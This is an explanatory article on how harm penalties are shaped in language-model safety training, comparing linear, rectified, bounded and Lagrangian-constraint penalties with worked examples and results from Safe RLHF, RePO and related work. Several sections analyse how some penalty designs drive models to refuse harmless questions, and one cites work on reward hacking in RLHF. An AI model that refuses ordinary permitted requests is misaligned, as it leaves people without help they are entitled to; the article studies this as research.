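# Should harm penalties stop once an AI model's output is clearly acceptable?

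## What does it mean for a harm penalty to level off?

A harm penalty is an amount that developers subtract from a language model's reward during training when a separate scoring model rates its output as harmful. Without one, training for helpfulness can favour any answer that gives users what they asked for, including instructions for a crime. The penalty levels off if lowering the harm rating past a certain point no longer raises the reward, so that the rewards for acceptable answers differ only by helpfulness. Under other formulas, a lower harm rating always raises the reward, even if the answer was already harmless.

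Whether the penalty levels off matters for ordinary questions on sensitive subjects. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix could get a frank answer, a heavily hedged one or a refusal, and all three might be acceptable. If the refusal has the lowest harm rating, a penalty that never levels off pushes training towards refusing. Evidence on whether this helps or does damage comes from safe reinforcement learning (a field that developed around robots and simulated control tasks), work on training with human feedback, and studies of how reliable the scoring models are.

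### Training on human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the standard method into three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example instructions and responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number for how good the answer is. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. Finally, the language model being trained generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The score usually covers the whole answer, so training treats a complete response as a single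 action.

Most reward models are based on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B equal to σ(R(A) − R(B)). R is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. If A scores two points higher than B, the modelled probability that people prefer A is about 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt therefore leaves the fit unchanged, so a reward of zero has no particular meaning. This is a problem for anyone who wants a penalty to level off where answers become acceptable, because the comparisons alone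 do not show where that point is.

Developers can locate the point where the penalty levels off with a second kind of label. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers check each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to child abuse, and mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. An answer can rank high on one and low on the other. For example, a complete recipe for methamphetamine counts as both helpful and extremely harmful under these definitions.

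The same group at Peking University used annotations of this kind for training in *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). They fitted a reward model to the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model to the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives every answer a harm score C. The rankings determine how far apart two answers score, and the labels set the zero point. The model is trained to score unsafe answers above an imagined borderline answer, whose score is exactly 0, and safe answers below it. A positive score therefore means harmful, and a score of 0 or less means acceptable. Workers also ranked pairs in which both answers were safe, so scores continue to vary below 0, and the scale has no floor.

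The KL penalty discourages training from moving the model's output distribution away from that of its starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the measure of distance between distributions.) A larger weight β on the penalty holds the model closer to its starting point. If training with this penalty reached its ideal end, each answer's probability would be its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(S/β), where S is the answer's total score, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer outscores another by D points, training therefore multiplies the odds of the first over the second by e^(D/β). Lambert notes that many developers now switch off the KL penalty when they train models to reason on problems with checkable answers.

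The advantage of an answer is how much better it scored than a baseline. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) defines it for reinforcement learning in general as the expected total reward after a given action in a given situation, minus the expected total from that situation on average. A common shortcut for language models is to sample several answers to one prompt and use their average score as the baseline. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

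Subtracting the baseline from every score cancels any amount common to all the answers, so it makes no difference whether a formula gives safe answers a bonus or just doesn't penalize them. Only how much the penalty changes from one answer to the next, its slope, matters.

### The shapes and their slopes

Leaving aside the KL penalty, an answer's total score is its reward R minus the harm penalty P(C), where C is its harm score. The slope of P at a given harm score is how much the total score rises, with R fixed, for each point the harm score falls.

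| Shape | Penalty P(C) | Slope at or below the limit | Slope above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | λC | λ | λ |
| Rectified | λ max(C, 0) | 0 | λ |
| Bounded | K σ(C) | K σ(C)(1 − σ(C)), shrinking towards 0 as C falls | the same formula, shrinking towards 0 as C rises |
| Constraint on the average | λ times the average of C, with a λ that moves | λ, for every output | λ, for every output |

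The linear penalty has the same slope everywhere, so lowering the harm score from −14 to −15 raises the reward as much as lowering it from +1 to 0. Its weight λ sets how much helpfulness offsets one unit of harm, and that amount is the same on both sides of the limit.

With the rectified penalty, the exchange rate applies only to harm above the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, the clearest case of a penalty that levels off. The penalty's slope jumps from 0 to λ at the limit, C = 0. Inside the acceptable region, only helpfulness and the KL penalty still affect the model's training.

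A bounded penalty such as Kσ(C) is steepest at the limit, where its slope is K/4, and flattens in both directions. With K = 10, the slope is 2.5 at a harm score of 0, about 0.18 at −4, and about three millionths at −15. Lowering the score always reduces the penalty, but in practice the reduction is negligible beyond a few points below the limit.

Under a constraint on the average, or expected constraint, developers require the average harm score over many outputs to stay below a limit and maximise helpfulness subject to that, rather than setting a penalty for harm directly. Dai and colleagues first aimed for a stricter constraint, C ≤ 0 for every answer to every prompt, but replaced it with the average because standard reinforcement learning does not easily guarantee a property of every possible response. They enforced the average with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight λ that rises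 while the model breaks the constraint and falls while it satisfies it. At any one moment the penalty is linear, so its slope is the same for an answer scoring −15 as for one scoring +3, and when λ shrinks, the slope shrinks for both.

Proximal Policy Optimization, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in much of this work, also has a "clip" that flattens its training objective, but it serves a different purpose from the devices above. It limits how much an answer's probability can change within a single round of updates. The next round starts from wherever the last one ended, so the clip does not affect whether lower harm scores keep earning reward.

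### Flat at which end?

The sigmoid flattens at both the safe end and the harmful end, and these are separate design choices. Flattening at the safe end removes the gain from making a harmless answer even more harmless. Flattening at the harmful end caps the penalty, so a very harmful answer is penalized little more than a moderately harmful one. That cap has its own dangers, which are part of the question of when pressure on harm should continue. A developer could cap the harmful end alone, with a penalty such as λ min(C, 10), and training would still push the scores of safe answers lower. From here on, "saturation" means flattening at the safe end unless otherwise noted.

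Wang and colleagues derived a formula that levels off only at the safe end. They call an answer "good" if people would prefer it to a reference answer that is itself good enough. If the aim is a model that produces good answers, and training uses a KL penalty, then the right quantity to maximise is log σ(R − R_ref), where R is the answer's score and R_ref is the reference answer's score. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. If C is the harm score measured from that reference, this is a penalty of log(1 + e^C), with slope σ(C). The slope is close to 1 for harmful answers, one half at the reference, and close to 0 well below it. The curve is a rectified penalty with λ = 1 and the kink smoothed out.

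In their example, people would prefer one answer to the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent of the time. Hardly anyone would notice the difference between the two answers. With raw Bradley–Terry scores and a KL weight of 1, training still multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10, compared with about 1.01 for the transformed score, which levels off.

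Where the curve levels off matters as much as whether it does. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a reference answer's score from the reward model's score and applies a sigmoid to the difference. The reference answer normally comes from the starting model, so the curve is steep where training begins and flattens once answers score much higher than the starting model's, which may or may not make them acceptable. The paper compares this method with a plain ceiling, min(R, 5), and with clipping to within one standard deviation of a running average, a window that moves as the model improves. All three methods shape an overall quality score, not a harm score. If a harm penalty leveled off at a point set by the starting model or a moving average, that point would have no fixed relation to the limit of acceptable harm, and a model that started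 out badly could reach it while still producing harmful answers.

A penalty can also level off because the safety score itself has a maximum. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). The reward is the product of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, each between 0 and 1. Every answer that fully complies with the content policy has s = 1, so among compliant answers only h affects the reward. The reward equals h minus a penalty of h × (1 − s), which is linear in the shortfall from full safety and levels off at zero because s cannot rise above 1. A well-explained refusal with constructive alternatives also counts as helpful, so it can still earn a good reward where a direct answer would break the policy.

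A linear penalty behaves like a saturating one if the score it uses cannot fall below "fully acceptable". The score used by Dai and colleagues is open-ended, so a linear penalty on it does not level off. A developer has to look at both the score and the formula to know which kind of penalty is in use.

### Each output or the average?

An expected constraint also stops penalizing the model at some point, but that point depends on the average harm score across all the model's answers. Peng and colleagues give an example with two answers, one with a harm score of −10 and one with +5. The average is −2.5, so the constraint holds even though one of the two answers is harmful. They call this offsetting of unsafe answers by safe ones "safety compensation".

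The remedy depends on the order of two operations. Averaging the harm scores and then rectifying the result, max(average of C, 0), gives 0 for the pair above, while rectifying each score and then averaging, average of max(C, 0), gives 2.5. Peng and colleagues rectify first. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) averages first. It subtracts a fixed weight times the amount by which the average harm exceeds a threshold, and nothing when the average is below it. Both methods are called rectified penalties, but they level off under different conditions. In Pandit and colleagues' version, the penalty pushes even safe answers to become safer when the average is too high, and stops pushing even harmful ones when the average is low enough.

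Pandit and colleagues defend the average by arguing that enforcing safety on each sample would mean constraining the worst possible response, which would make optimisation brittle. This is a fair objection to a hard guarantee, but it has less force against Peng and colleagues' penalty at any finite weight, because that penalty adds up the excess harm over sampled answers and doesn't require finding the worst one.

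Compensation arose partly by accident when the idea was adapted for language models. In Belouadah and colleagues' standard formulation, costs are never negative. A robot that avoids every hazard incurs a cost of zero and cannot do better. Clean episodes leave room in the budget for bad ones, but they cannot add to the budget. The cost model of Dai and colleagues has no such floor, so an answer with a cost of −10 offsets two at +5, and one at −15 offsets three.

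*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) compares three options for supervised fine-tuning: a fixed weight with no explicit constraint, a single multiplier for a constraint on the average, and one multiplier for each training sample. In its safety experiment, the probability of a refusal must exceed one threshold on every unsafe prompt and stay under another on every safe prompt. Each requirement has its own weight, which can be high for one prompt and zero for another. The constraint on safe prompts is unusual in this literature because it treats too much refusing as a violation, while most harm penalties leave that to the helpfulness score.

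### A worked example

Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the language model has four candidate answers. The frank answer names the combinations and explains the gases. The hedged answer is vaguer and mostly urges caution. The third is a refusal, and the unsafe answer explains how to produce the gas on purpose. Their helpfulness and harm scores are invented for the purpose:

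| Prompt 1 | Helpfulness R | Harm score C | Total, linear | Total, rectified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | −4 | 8 + 4λ | 8 |
| Hedged | 6 | −7 | 6 + 7λ | 6 |
| Refusal | 1 | −15 | 1 + 15λ | 1 |
| Unsafe | 9 | +3 | 9 − 3λ | 9 − 3λ |

A developer should want the frank answer, since it is the most helpful of the acceptable answers. With a linear penalty, it beats the unsafe answer when 8 + 4λ exceeds 9 − 3λ, which means λ is above 1/7. It beats the refusal when 8 + 4λ exceeds 1 + 15λ, which means λ is below 7/11, or about 0.64. So the frank answer scores highest only when λ is between 1/7 and 7/11. Above 7/11 the refusal scores highest, however large λ gets. The hedged answer never scores highest, because any λ large enough for it to beat the frank answer is also large enough for the refusal to beat both.

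With a rectified penalty, the acceptable answers keep their helpfulness scores at any weight λ. The frank answer wins for every λ above 1/3, with no maximum. The minimum of 1/3 is higher than the minimum under the linear penalty because the frank answer no longer gets credit for its four points of margin.

With a weight of one half, the linear penalty handles Prompt 1, but it fails on a second prompt. Suppose someone asks how burglars get past a common door lock. An acceptable answer describes the weakness and how to fix it, with a helpfulness score of 7 and a harm score of −1. An unsafe answer gives full instructions, with a helpfulness score of 9 and a harm score of +1. Under the linear penalty, the acceptable answer scores higher when 7 + λ exceeds 9 − λ, so λ must be above 1. Prompt 1 required λ to be below 7/11, so no single weight works for both prompts. Under the rectified penalty,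 the acceptable answer scores higher when 7 exceeds 9 − λ, and any weight above 2 works for both.

The linear penalty fails here because it weighs harm against helpfulness at the same rate on both prompts. On prompt 2, the rate must be high enough that two points of helpfulness don't outweigh two points of harm. On prompt 1, it must be low enough to discourage a refusal that gives up seven points of helpfulness to improve the harm score by eleven points, all within the acceptable region.

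The bounded penalty Kσ(C) also passes the test. The frank answer wins on prompt 1 for K between about 1.1 and 117, and the acceptable answer wins on prompt 2 for K above about 4.3, so any K between about 4.3 and 117 works for both. K still has a maximum because the sigmoid never becomes perfectly flat, but it is far above the minimum.

Advantages show how these scores would affect training. Suppose the language model samples each of the four answers to prompt 1 once, and the baseline is their average score.

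| Prompt 1 | Advantage, linear, λ = 3 | Advantage, rectified, λ = 3 | Advantage, bounded, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | −3.25 | +4.25 | +4.2 |
| Hedged | +3.75 | +2.25 | +2.4 |
| Refusal | +22.75 | −2.75 | −2.6 |
| Unsafe | −23.25 | −3.75 | −4.1 |

All of these settings discourage the unsafe answer. The linear penalty also discourages the frank answer, and it reinforces the refusal about six times as strongly as the hedged answer. A KL penalty makes these effects smaller but doesn't reverse them. With λ = 1 and β = 1, the linear penalty multiplies the odds of a refusal over the frank answer by about 55, while the rectified penalty multiplies the odds of the frank answer over a refusal by about 1,100.

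A constraint on the average fails differently. If the two prompts are equally common and the average harm score must be at most 0, the most helpful model that satisfies the constraint always gives the unsafe answer to prompt 2. Giving only frank answers to prompt 1 would more than offset the harm scores from prompt 2, so the model also gives the unsafe answer to prompt 1 three times in seven. The average harm score is then exactly 0, even though five answers in seven are harmful. Real training would not reach this optimum exactly, but the constraint allows it.

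Some experimental evidence supports the claim that a single linear weight works badly. Dai and colleagues trained models with a linear penalty at seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 judged that the very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and that the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than their own method. This fits the example but does not isolate the cause. Their method used an average constraint with a moving weight, so the experiment compares a fixed exchange rate with an adjustable one. It did not test a penalty that levels off for each output.

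The example also relies on two assumptions that favour levelling off. The first is that the harm score is accurate, so that +1 and −1 lie on opposite sides of the limit. The second is that differences in harm within the acceptable region don't matter. If the step from −4 to −15 were a real reduction in harm that somebody cared about, it might be correct to prefer the refusal.

A penalty that levels off at zero also depends on the cost model putting zero in the right place, which it may not do. Pandit and colleagues report that the Safe RLHF cost model gave a clearly positive score to a reply that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith or wait. Suppose the cost model makes a similar error on prompt 1 and scores all four answers five points too high. The frank answer now has a harm score of +1 and the hedged one −2. Under a rectified penalty the frank answer totals 8 − λ and the hedged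 one 6, so the hedged answer wins at any weight above 2, which is what prompt 2 requires. The linear penalty does no better or worse than before on this pair of prompts, because moving the zero takes 5λ off every answer to prompt 1 and leaves their order unchanged.

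## Does a Lagrangian method stop pushing once its constraint is met?

A Lagrangian method stops pushing only if the model would stay within the limit without any penalty. Otherwise the multiplier settles at a positive value, and training keeps rewarding lower harm scores for every answer, including those that were already acceptable.

### Where the multiplier comes from

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit d on the expected total cost. The best policy (rule for choosing actions) has the highest expected reward among those within the limit. When a developer scores a language model on whole answers, the prompt is the state,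 the answer is the action, and the process ends after one step. The problem is then to maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d, where J_R is the average helpfulness score and J_C the average harm score.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this framework as the standard for training systems that must stay safe while they learn. They preferred it to trading off several objectives because safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer". The limit d marks that point, but the usual way of enforcing it doesn't flatten the reward for an individual answer.

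That method starts from the Lagrangian, L = J_R − λ(J_C − d), with λ at or above zero. An imagined opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If J_C is above d, raising λ lowers L without limit. If J_C is below d, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_R. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the most helpful one within the limit. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to treat constrained reinforcement learning as a special case of training against the worst objective in a set.

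In practice, developers hold λ fixed while they improve the policy, then adjust λ and repeat. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive what this should converge to for a language model with a KL penalty. They assume Slater's condition, which here means that at least one policy has an average harm score strictly below the limit. At any fixed λ, the best policy has the exponential form given earlier for training with a KL penalty, with R − λC as the total score. As λ rises, that policy's average harm score falls at a rate equal to the variance of the harm score among its answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A simple search can therefore find the λ at which the average harm score equals the limit.

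At the optimum, λ(J_C − d) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. Either the multiplier λ is zero or the average J_C equals the limit d. The multiplier can be zero only if the model trained for helpfulness alone already satisfies the constraint. Otherwise, the multiplier has to stay positive, because training for helpfulness alone would push the average back above the limit.

The two prompts from the earlier worked example show how this affects acceptable answers. Suppose again that they are equally common, that the average harm score must be at most 0, and that there is no KL penalty. The multiplier settles at 1/7, where the frank and unsafe answers about cleaning products have equal totals. Loosening the limit by one point would raise average helpfulness by 1/7 of a point, which is why economists call such a multiplier a shadow price. With this multiplier, the refusal still gets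 15/7 points of credit for its low harm score, against 4/7 for the frank answer, but the difference is too small to give the refusal the higher total.

If the developer tightens the limit to −3, the multiplier rises to 7/11 and the frank answer ties with the refusal. The most helpful model within the new limit refuses the harmless question about cleaning products three times in eleven, but still gives full instructions for getting past the lock every time. Switching from the frank answer to the refusal loses 7 points of helpfulness and lowers the harm score by 11, while switching to the acceptable answer about the lock loses 2 points and lowers it by 2. The refusal therefore loses less helpfulness for each point it takes off the average harm score.

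### Following the multiplier through training

The standard update adds a small multiple of the violation to the multiplier and never lets it go negative:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η controls how fast the multiplier moves. The table follows eight updates with a limit of 0, a step size of 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 0.5. The average harm scores are invented. The last column shows 11λ − 7, the refusal's total score minus the frank answer's for the cleaning-products prompt.

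| Update | Average harm score | New λ | Refusal's lead over frank answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | +3 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 3 | +2 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| 4 | +1 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 6 | −1 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| 7 | −2 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 8 | −2 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The multiplier peaks at update 5, when the model first meets the limit. After three more updates inside the limit, the refusal still scores four points higher than the frank answer. The frank answer would score higher again only after two further updates with the average at −2. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it falls only as later updates with the average below the limit offset those violations.

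### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues used a different update, which works on the logarithm of the multiplier:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d)

Under this rule, the multiplier λ can get close to zero but never reach it, and it falls more and more slowly because each step shrinks as λ does. Suppose the average stays two points below the limit and α is 0.04, the value used in the second and third training rounds. The multiplier then takes about 110 updates to fall from 1 to 0.1, and about 1,100 more to fall to 0.01. The standard rule with the same α would take it from 1 to zero in 13 updates.

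The limit also changed between rounds, from 0, the edge of the acceptable region, in the first to −3 in the second and third. In those later rounds the multiplier rose whenever the average was above −3, so the pressure eased only when the average was well inside the acceptable region. The multiplier would have risen even if every answer had scored −2 and so counted as acceptable. Lowering the limit had a reasonable aim, since a limit on the average still allows individual harmful answers, and a lower limit makes them rarer.

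Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model whose answers to their test prompts fell about evenly on either side of the boundary. In each round, they generated answers, had crowdworkers label them, trained a new reward model and a new cost model, and ran reinforcement learning with the moving multiplier. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, which they added to the training set.

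Crowdworkers labelled 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's answers to the test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent after the third round. In head-to-head comparisons by human judges, the final model gained about 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. On the usual version of that scale, these gaps mean that judges would prefer the final model about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

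These are large gains for a method from 2023, and they show that an average constraint need not ruin helpfulness. It's unclear how much of the gain came from the multiplier, because every round also brought new prompts, labels and scoring models. The comparison with seven fixed weights is better evidence of the multiplier's effect, and the moving multiplier did outperform them. Dai and colleagues also report that by the third round the model was safe enough that training mostly had to maintain harmlessness. In that round, the scores on the test prompts moved towards higher helpfulness, as one would expect if the pressure on harm had eased.

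### Overshoot and how to reduce it

Research on simulated robots has studied the multiplier's delay more closely than research on language models has. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave that research a common set of tasks, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards, fragile objects and moving obstacles. By default, a time step gets a penalty of 1 if it includes an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues tested Lagrangian versions of two standard algorithms on these tasks and were surprised that they did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method that calculates a new penalty coefficient at every update.

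Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the standard multiplier made costs oscillate, or overshoot the limit and settle slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. They traced this to the running total. Control engineers call a rule that responds only to accumulated error "integral control", and it tends to oscillate because it keeps acting on errors that have already gone away. Their remedy adds two terms:

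λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current violation, J_C − d, and I is the running total of past violations. The last term, ∂, is the rise in average cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell. The three constants set the weight of each term. On the sequence in the table, adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.5 would make the penalty rise and fall sooner. The multiplier would be 2.9 instead of 0.9 after the first update, and 0.2 instead of 1.2 after the seventh.

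In their experiments, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high. Making the integral term faster also removed the oscillation, but it lowered rewards, apparently because the multiplier swung between extremes. *Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. Its results also show that limiting the average cost can leave the worst episodes no better. In one of its car-driving tasks, PID control lowered the average cost per episode from about 20 to 14, but the cost at the 99th percentile was 83, compared with 68 for training without a constraint.

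PID control changes the timing of the pressure but not its final level. When the average settles at the limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero and the multiplier equals K_I I, the same positive value as under the standard rule. The ∂ term also adds pressure when the average is below the limit but rising. Stooke and colleagues consider this an advantage because it slows the approach to the limit and leaves more time for someone to step in.

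*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) uses no multiplier. Before each update, its algorithm estimates the average cost, then works only on improving the reward if that cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and only on lowering the cost otherwise. It therefore stops pushing the cost down as soon as the estimated average is acceptable, because there is no accumulated multiplier that has to shrink first. In tests on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a two-link arm, CRPO kept costs almost exactly at the limit. A Lagrangian method enforced the limits too strictly at some times and too loosely at others, and earned less reward.

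CRPO comes closest among these methods to a clean stop, but its pressure to lower cost still depends on the average across answers. While that average is too high, each cost-reducing step favours lower scores for acceptable answers too. If steps that improve helpfulness keep raising the average back over the limit, the algorithm has to keep switching between the two kinds of step. With steps of equal size, matching the balance set by a multiplier of λ requires a share λ/(1 + λ) of the steps to lower cost. For the worked example's multiplier of 7/11, that is 7 steps in 18. Over many updates, this has the same effect on acceptable answers as a positive multiplier.

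### Barriers that push inside the limit

Some methods deliberately keep pushing after the constraint is met. *IPO* (Interior-point Policy Optimization, 2019) adds a logarithmic barrier, (1/t) log(d − J_C), to the training objective. According to *CSPO*, this term falls towards minus infinity as the average approaches the limit, which strongly discourages crossing it.

Differentiating the barrier gives a weight of 1/(t(d − J_C)) on the average harm score, J_C, where d is the limit. With t = 20, the weight is 0.5 when the average is 0.1 points inside the limit, 0.05 at one point and 0.005 at ten points. A larger t makes the weight smaller at any given distance and confines strong pressure to a narrower band near the limit. The weight never reaches zero, so the barrier keeps pushing even if the most helpful model already satisfies the constraint, whereas a Lagrange multiplier goes to zero in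 that case.

The reason for accepting some lost reward is safety during training. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses a log barrier to keep the policy inside the limit throughout training. This can justify the lost reward for a robot that could injure someone while learning. The case is weaker for a language model whose training answers go only to a scoring model, since a bad answer harms nobody. Barriers also need a starting point inside the limit, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Stooke and colleagues point out that this is a problem when the cost estimates are noisy.

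### The same price without reinforcement learning

Newer methods for language models enforce the constraint differently but keep the linear penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The method first applies ordinary DPO to the helpfulness comparisons. It then trains a second language model on the harm comparisons, using the first for information about helpfulness, and adjusts the multiplier between rounds. This requires two trained models, whereas Safe RLHF requires three (a reward model, a cost model and the final language model).

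At each value of λ, the training target is the policy that maximises R − λC with a KL penalty, as in Safe RLHF. If two safe answers are equally helpful, training therefore still raises the probability of the one with the lower harm score relative to the other. The second training objective also divides by λ, so it is undefined at λ = 0. Du and colleagues report a state-of-the-art balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, although they describe their results as comparable to those of one earlier method, P-SACPO. They considered requiring every answer to score at or below 0, but called that problem hard to solve with neural networks and constrained the average score instead, as Dai and colleagues had.

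Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. They estimate λ from a small set of prompts with several sampled answers each, and use R − λC to choose among answers when the model is in use. In the simplest version, the system generates several complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. This did best among the methods they tested that need no retraining, and it came close to methods that retrain the model. However, the score has no threshold at which an answer counts as safe enough, so with λ above 7/11 the system would pick the refusal over the frank answer whenever both were among the samples, even though both are acceptable.

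### Constraints or fixed penalties?

A moving multiplier has advantages over a fixed weight. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers with a non-negotiable requirement should normally solve a constrained problem instead of adding a fixed-weight penalty.

They argue in part that sometimes no fixed weight works. Their example is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below some ε between 0 and 1, with x between 0 and π/2. The solution is x = arcsin ε, exactly at the limit. Minimising cos x + c sin x instead leads to one end of the range: any weight c below 1 gives π/2, which breaks the constraint, and any weight above 1 gives 0, which satisfies it by more than necessary and makes cos x as large as possible. A moving multiplier finds the solution, but only with the kind of damping Stooke and colleagues introduced.

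This part of the case is weaker for language models, because they can give different answers to the same prompt with different probabilities. Chittepu and colleagues show that the problem has no such gap when it is solved over all possible output distributions. With a KL penalty, fixing the weight at its optimal value gives the same policy as the constraint. Real training adjusts a network's parameters and may not reach that policy, but a developer's main obstacle is that nobody knows the optimal weight in advance.

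Finding a suitable fixed penalty weight can take many attempts, and Ramirez and colleagues give two examples. In the first, they searched for a weight that would set half of a network's parameters to zero, which took seven full training runs. In the second, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of 20 fixed weights brought that average to 70 per cent, while 15 of 20 step sizes for a moving multiplier did. Accuracy was 84 per cent with the multiplier and 74 per cent with the closest fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked.

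They also argue that a stated limit makes developers accountable. Anyone can check whether a model meets a limit, whereas a developer who lowers a penalty weight can pass the change off as routine tuning. Safe RLHF partly supports this, since its published settings show the limit moving from 0 to −3. But the limit is set on a learned scale, and each round used a new cost model, so −3 may not have meant the same thing in the second round as in the third.

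The best reply, which Ramirez and colleagues raise themselves, is that a penalty may describe the problem better than a constraint when the quantity is only a proxy and has no clear threshold. They answer that their argument covers only non-negotiable requirements, for which an acceptable trade-off isn't good enough. That doesn't settle what the requirement is for harm scores. A developer may insist that the model never help with a serious crime, but it is hard to see why anyone would insist that a cost model's average output stay below −3. A limit on the average also allows the trade in their own example of how fixed penalties fail, where a language model that must produce no unsafe responses ends up producing a few for a modest gain in helpfulness.

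Ramirez and colleagues also exempt classical penalty methods from their criticism of fixed linear weights. These methods penalize a solution only for the amount by which it breaks a constraint. The rectified penalty, λ max(C, 0), does the same for each answer and levels off once the constraint is met, so a developer could accept the whole criticism and still use it.

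## What happens when the penalty is switched off output by output?

Peng and colleagues trained language models with a harm penalty that stops at the limit for each answer. The models were safer and more helpful than those trained with Safe RLHF. Their acceptable answers ended up about as far below the limit as Safe RLHF's, rather than staying near it, even though a lower score no longer earned any reward.

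Meta and OpenAI have also trained released models with rewards that stop depending on harm once an output is safe enough. OpenAI's published results are good, but OpenAI changed the whole training method, so it is hard to tell how much the shape of the penalty contributed.

### Safety compensation in training

Peng and colleagues tested whether safety compensation, the offsetting of harmful answers by safe ones, matters in practice. They chose sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B started with different average harm scores. On one set, the average was already below 0, which met the constraint, although nearly half of the answers were harmful. Safe RLHF therefore made the model no safer on that set, but the per-answer penalty reduced the number of harmful answers.

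The researchers ran the same comparison on a set with an average score near 0 and on one with an average above 0, training five times with different random seeds. In the last steps of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still harmful under Safe RLHF, but only a few were under the per-answer penalty. This is the most direct evidence for rectifying each score before averaging, although the same cost model was used to guide the training and to count the harmful answers.

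### RePO step by step

Peng and colleagues call their algorithm Rectified Policy Optimization, or RePO. It relies on a simple fact about max(C, 0): because this quantity is never negative, its average is 0 only if every answer is acceptable. A strict requirement on every answer therefore becomes a requirement on one average, which ordinary reinforcement learning can handle. Each round of training has five steps:

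1. The language model answers a batch of prompts. A reward model and a cost model, both fixed, give each answer a helpfulness score R and a harm score C.
2. The algorithm sorts the answers into a safe group, with C at or below 0, and an unsafe group.
3. For a safe answer, the training objective contains only its helpfulness advantage. For an unsafe answer, it is the helpfulness advantage minus λ times the harm advantage, all divided by 1 + λ.
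4. The algorithm adds up the objectives of both groups, divides by the batch size and updates the language model.
5. It raises the penalty weight: λ ← min(λ + α × average of max(C, 0), λ_max).

The weight λ can never fall, because the amount added in step 5 is never negative. A Lagrange multiplier falls when the average is below the limit, but the average of max(C, 0) can never be below its limit of 0. Slater's condition fails for the same reason, so Peng and colleagues do not treat λ as a Lagrange multiplier. They rely on a weight that keeps growing until harmful answers are no longer worthwhile.

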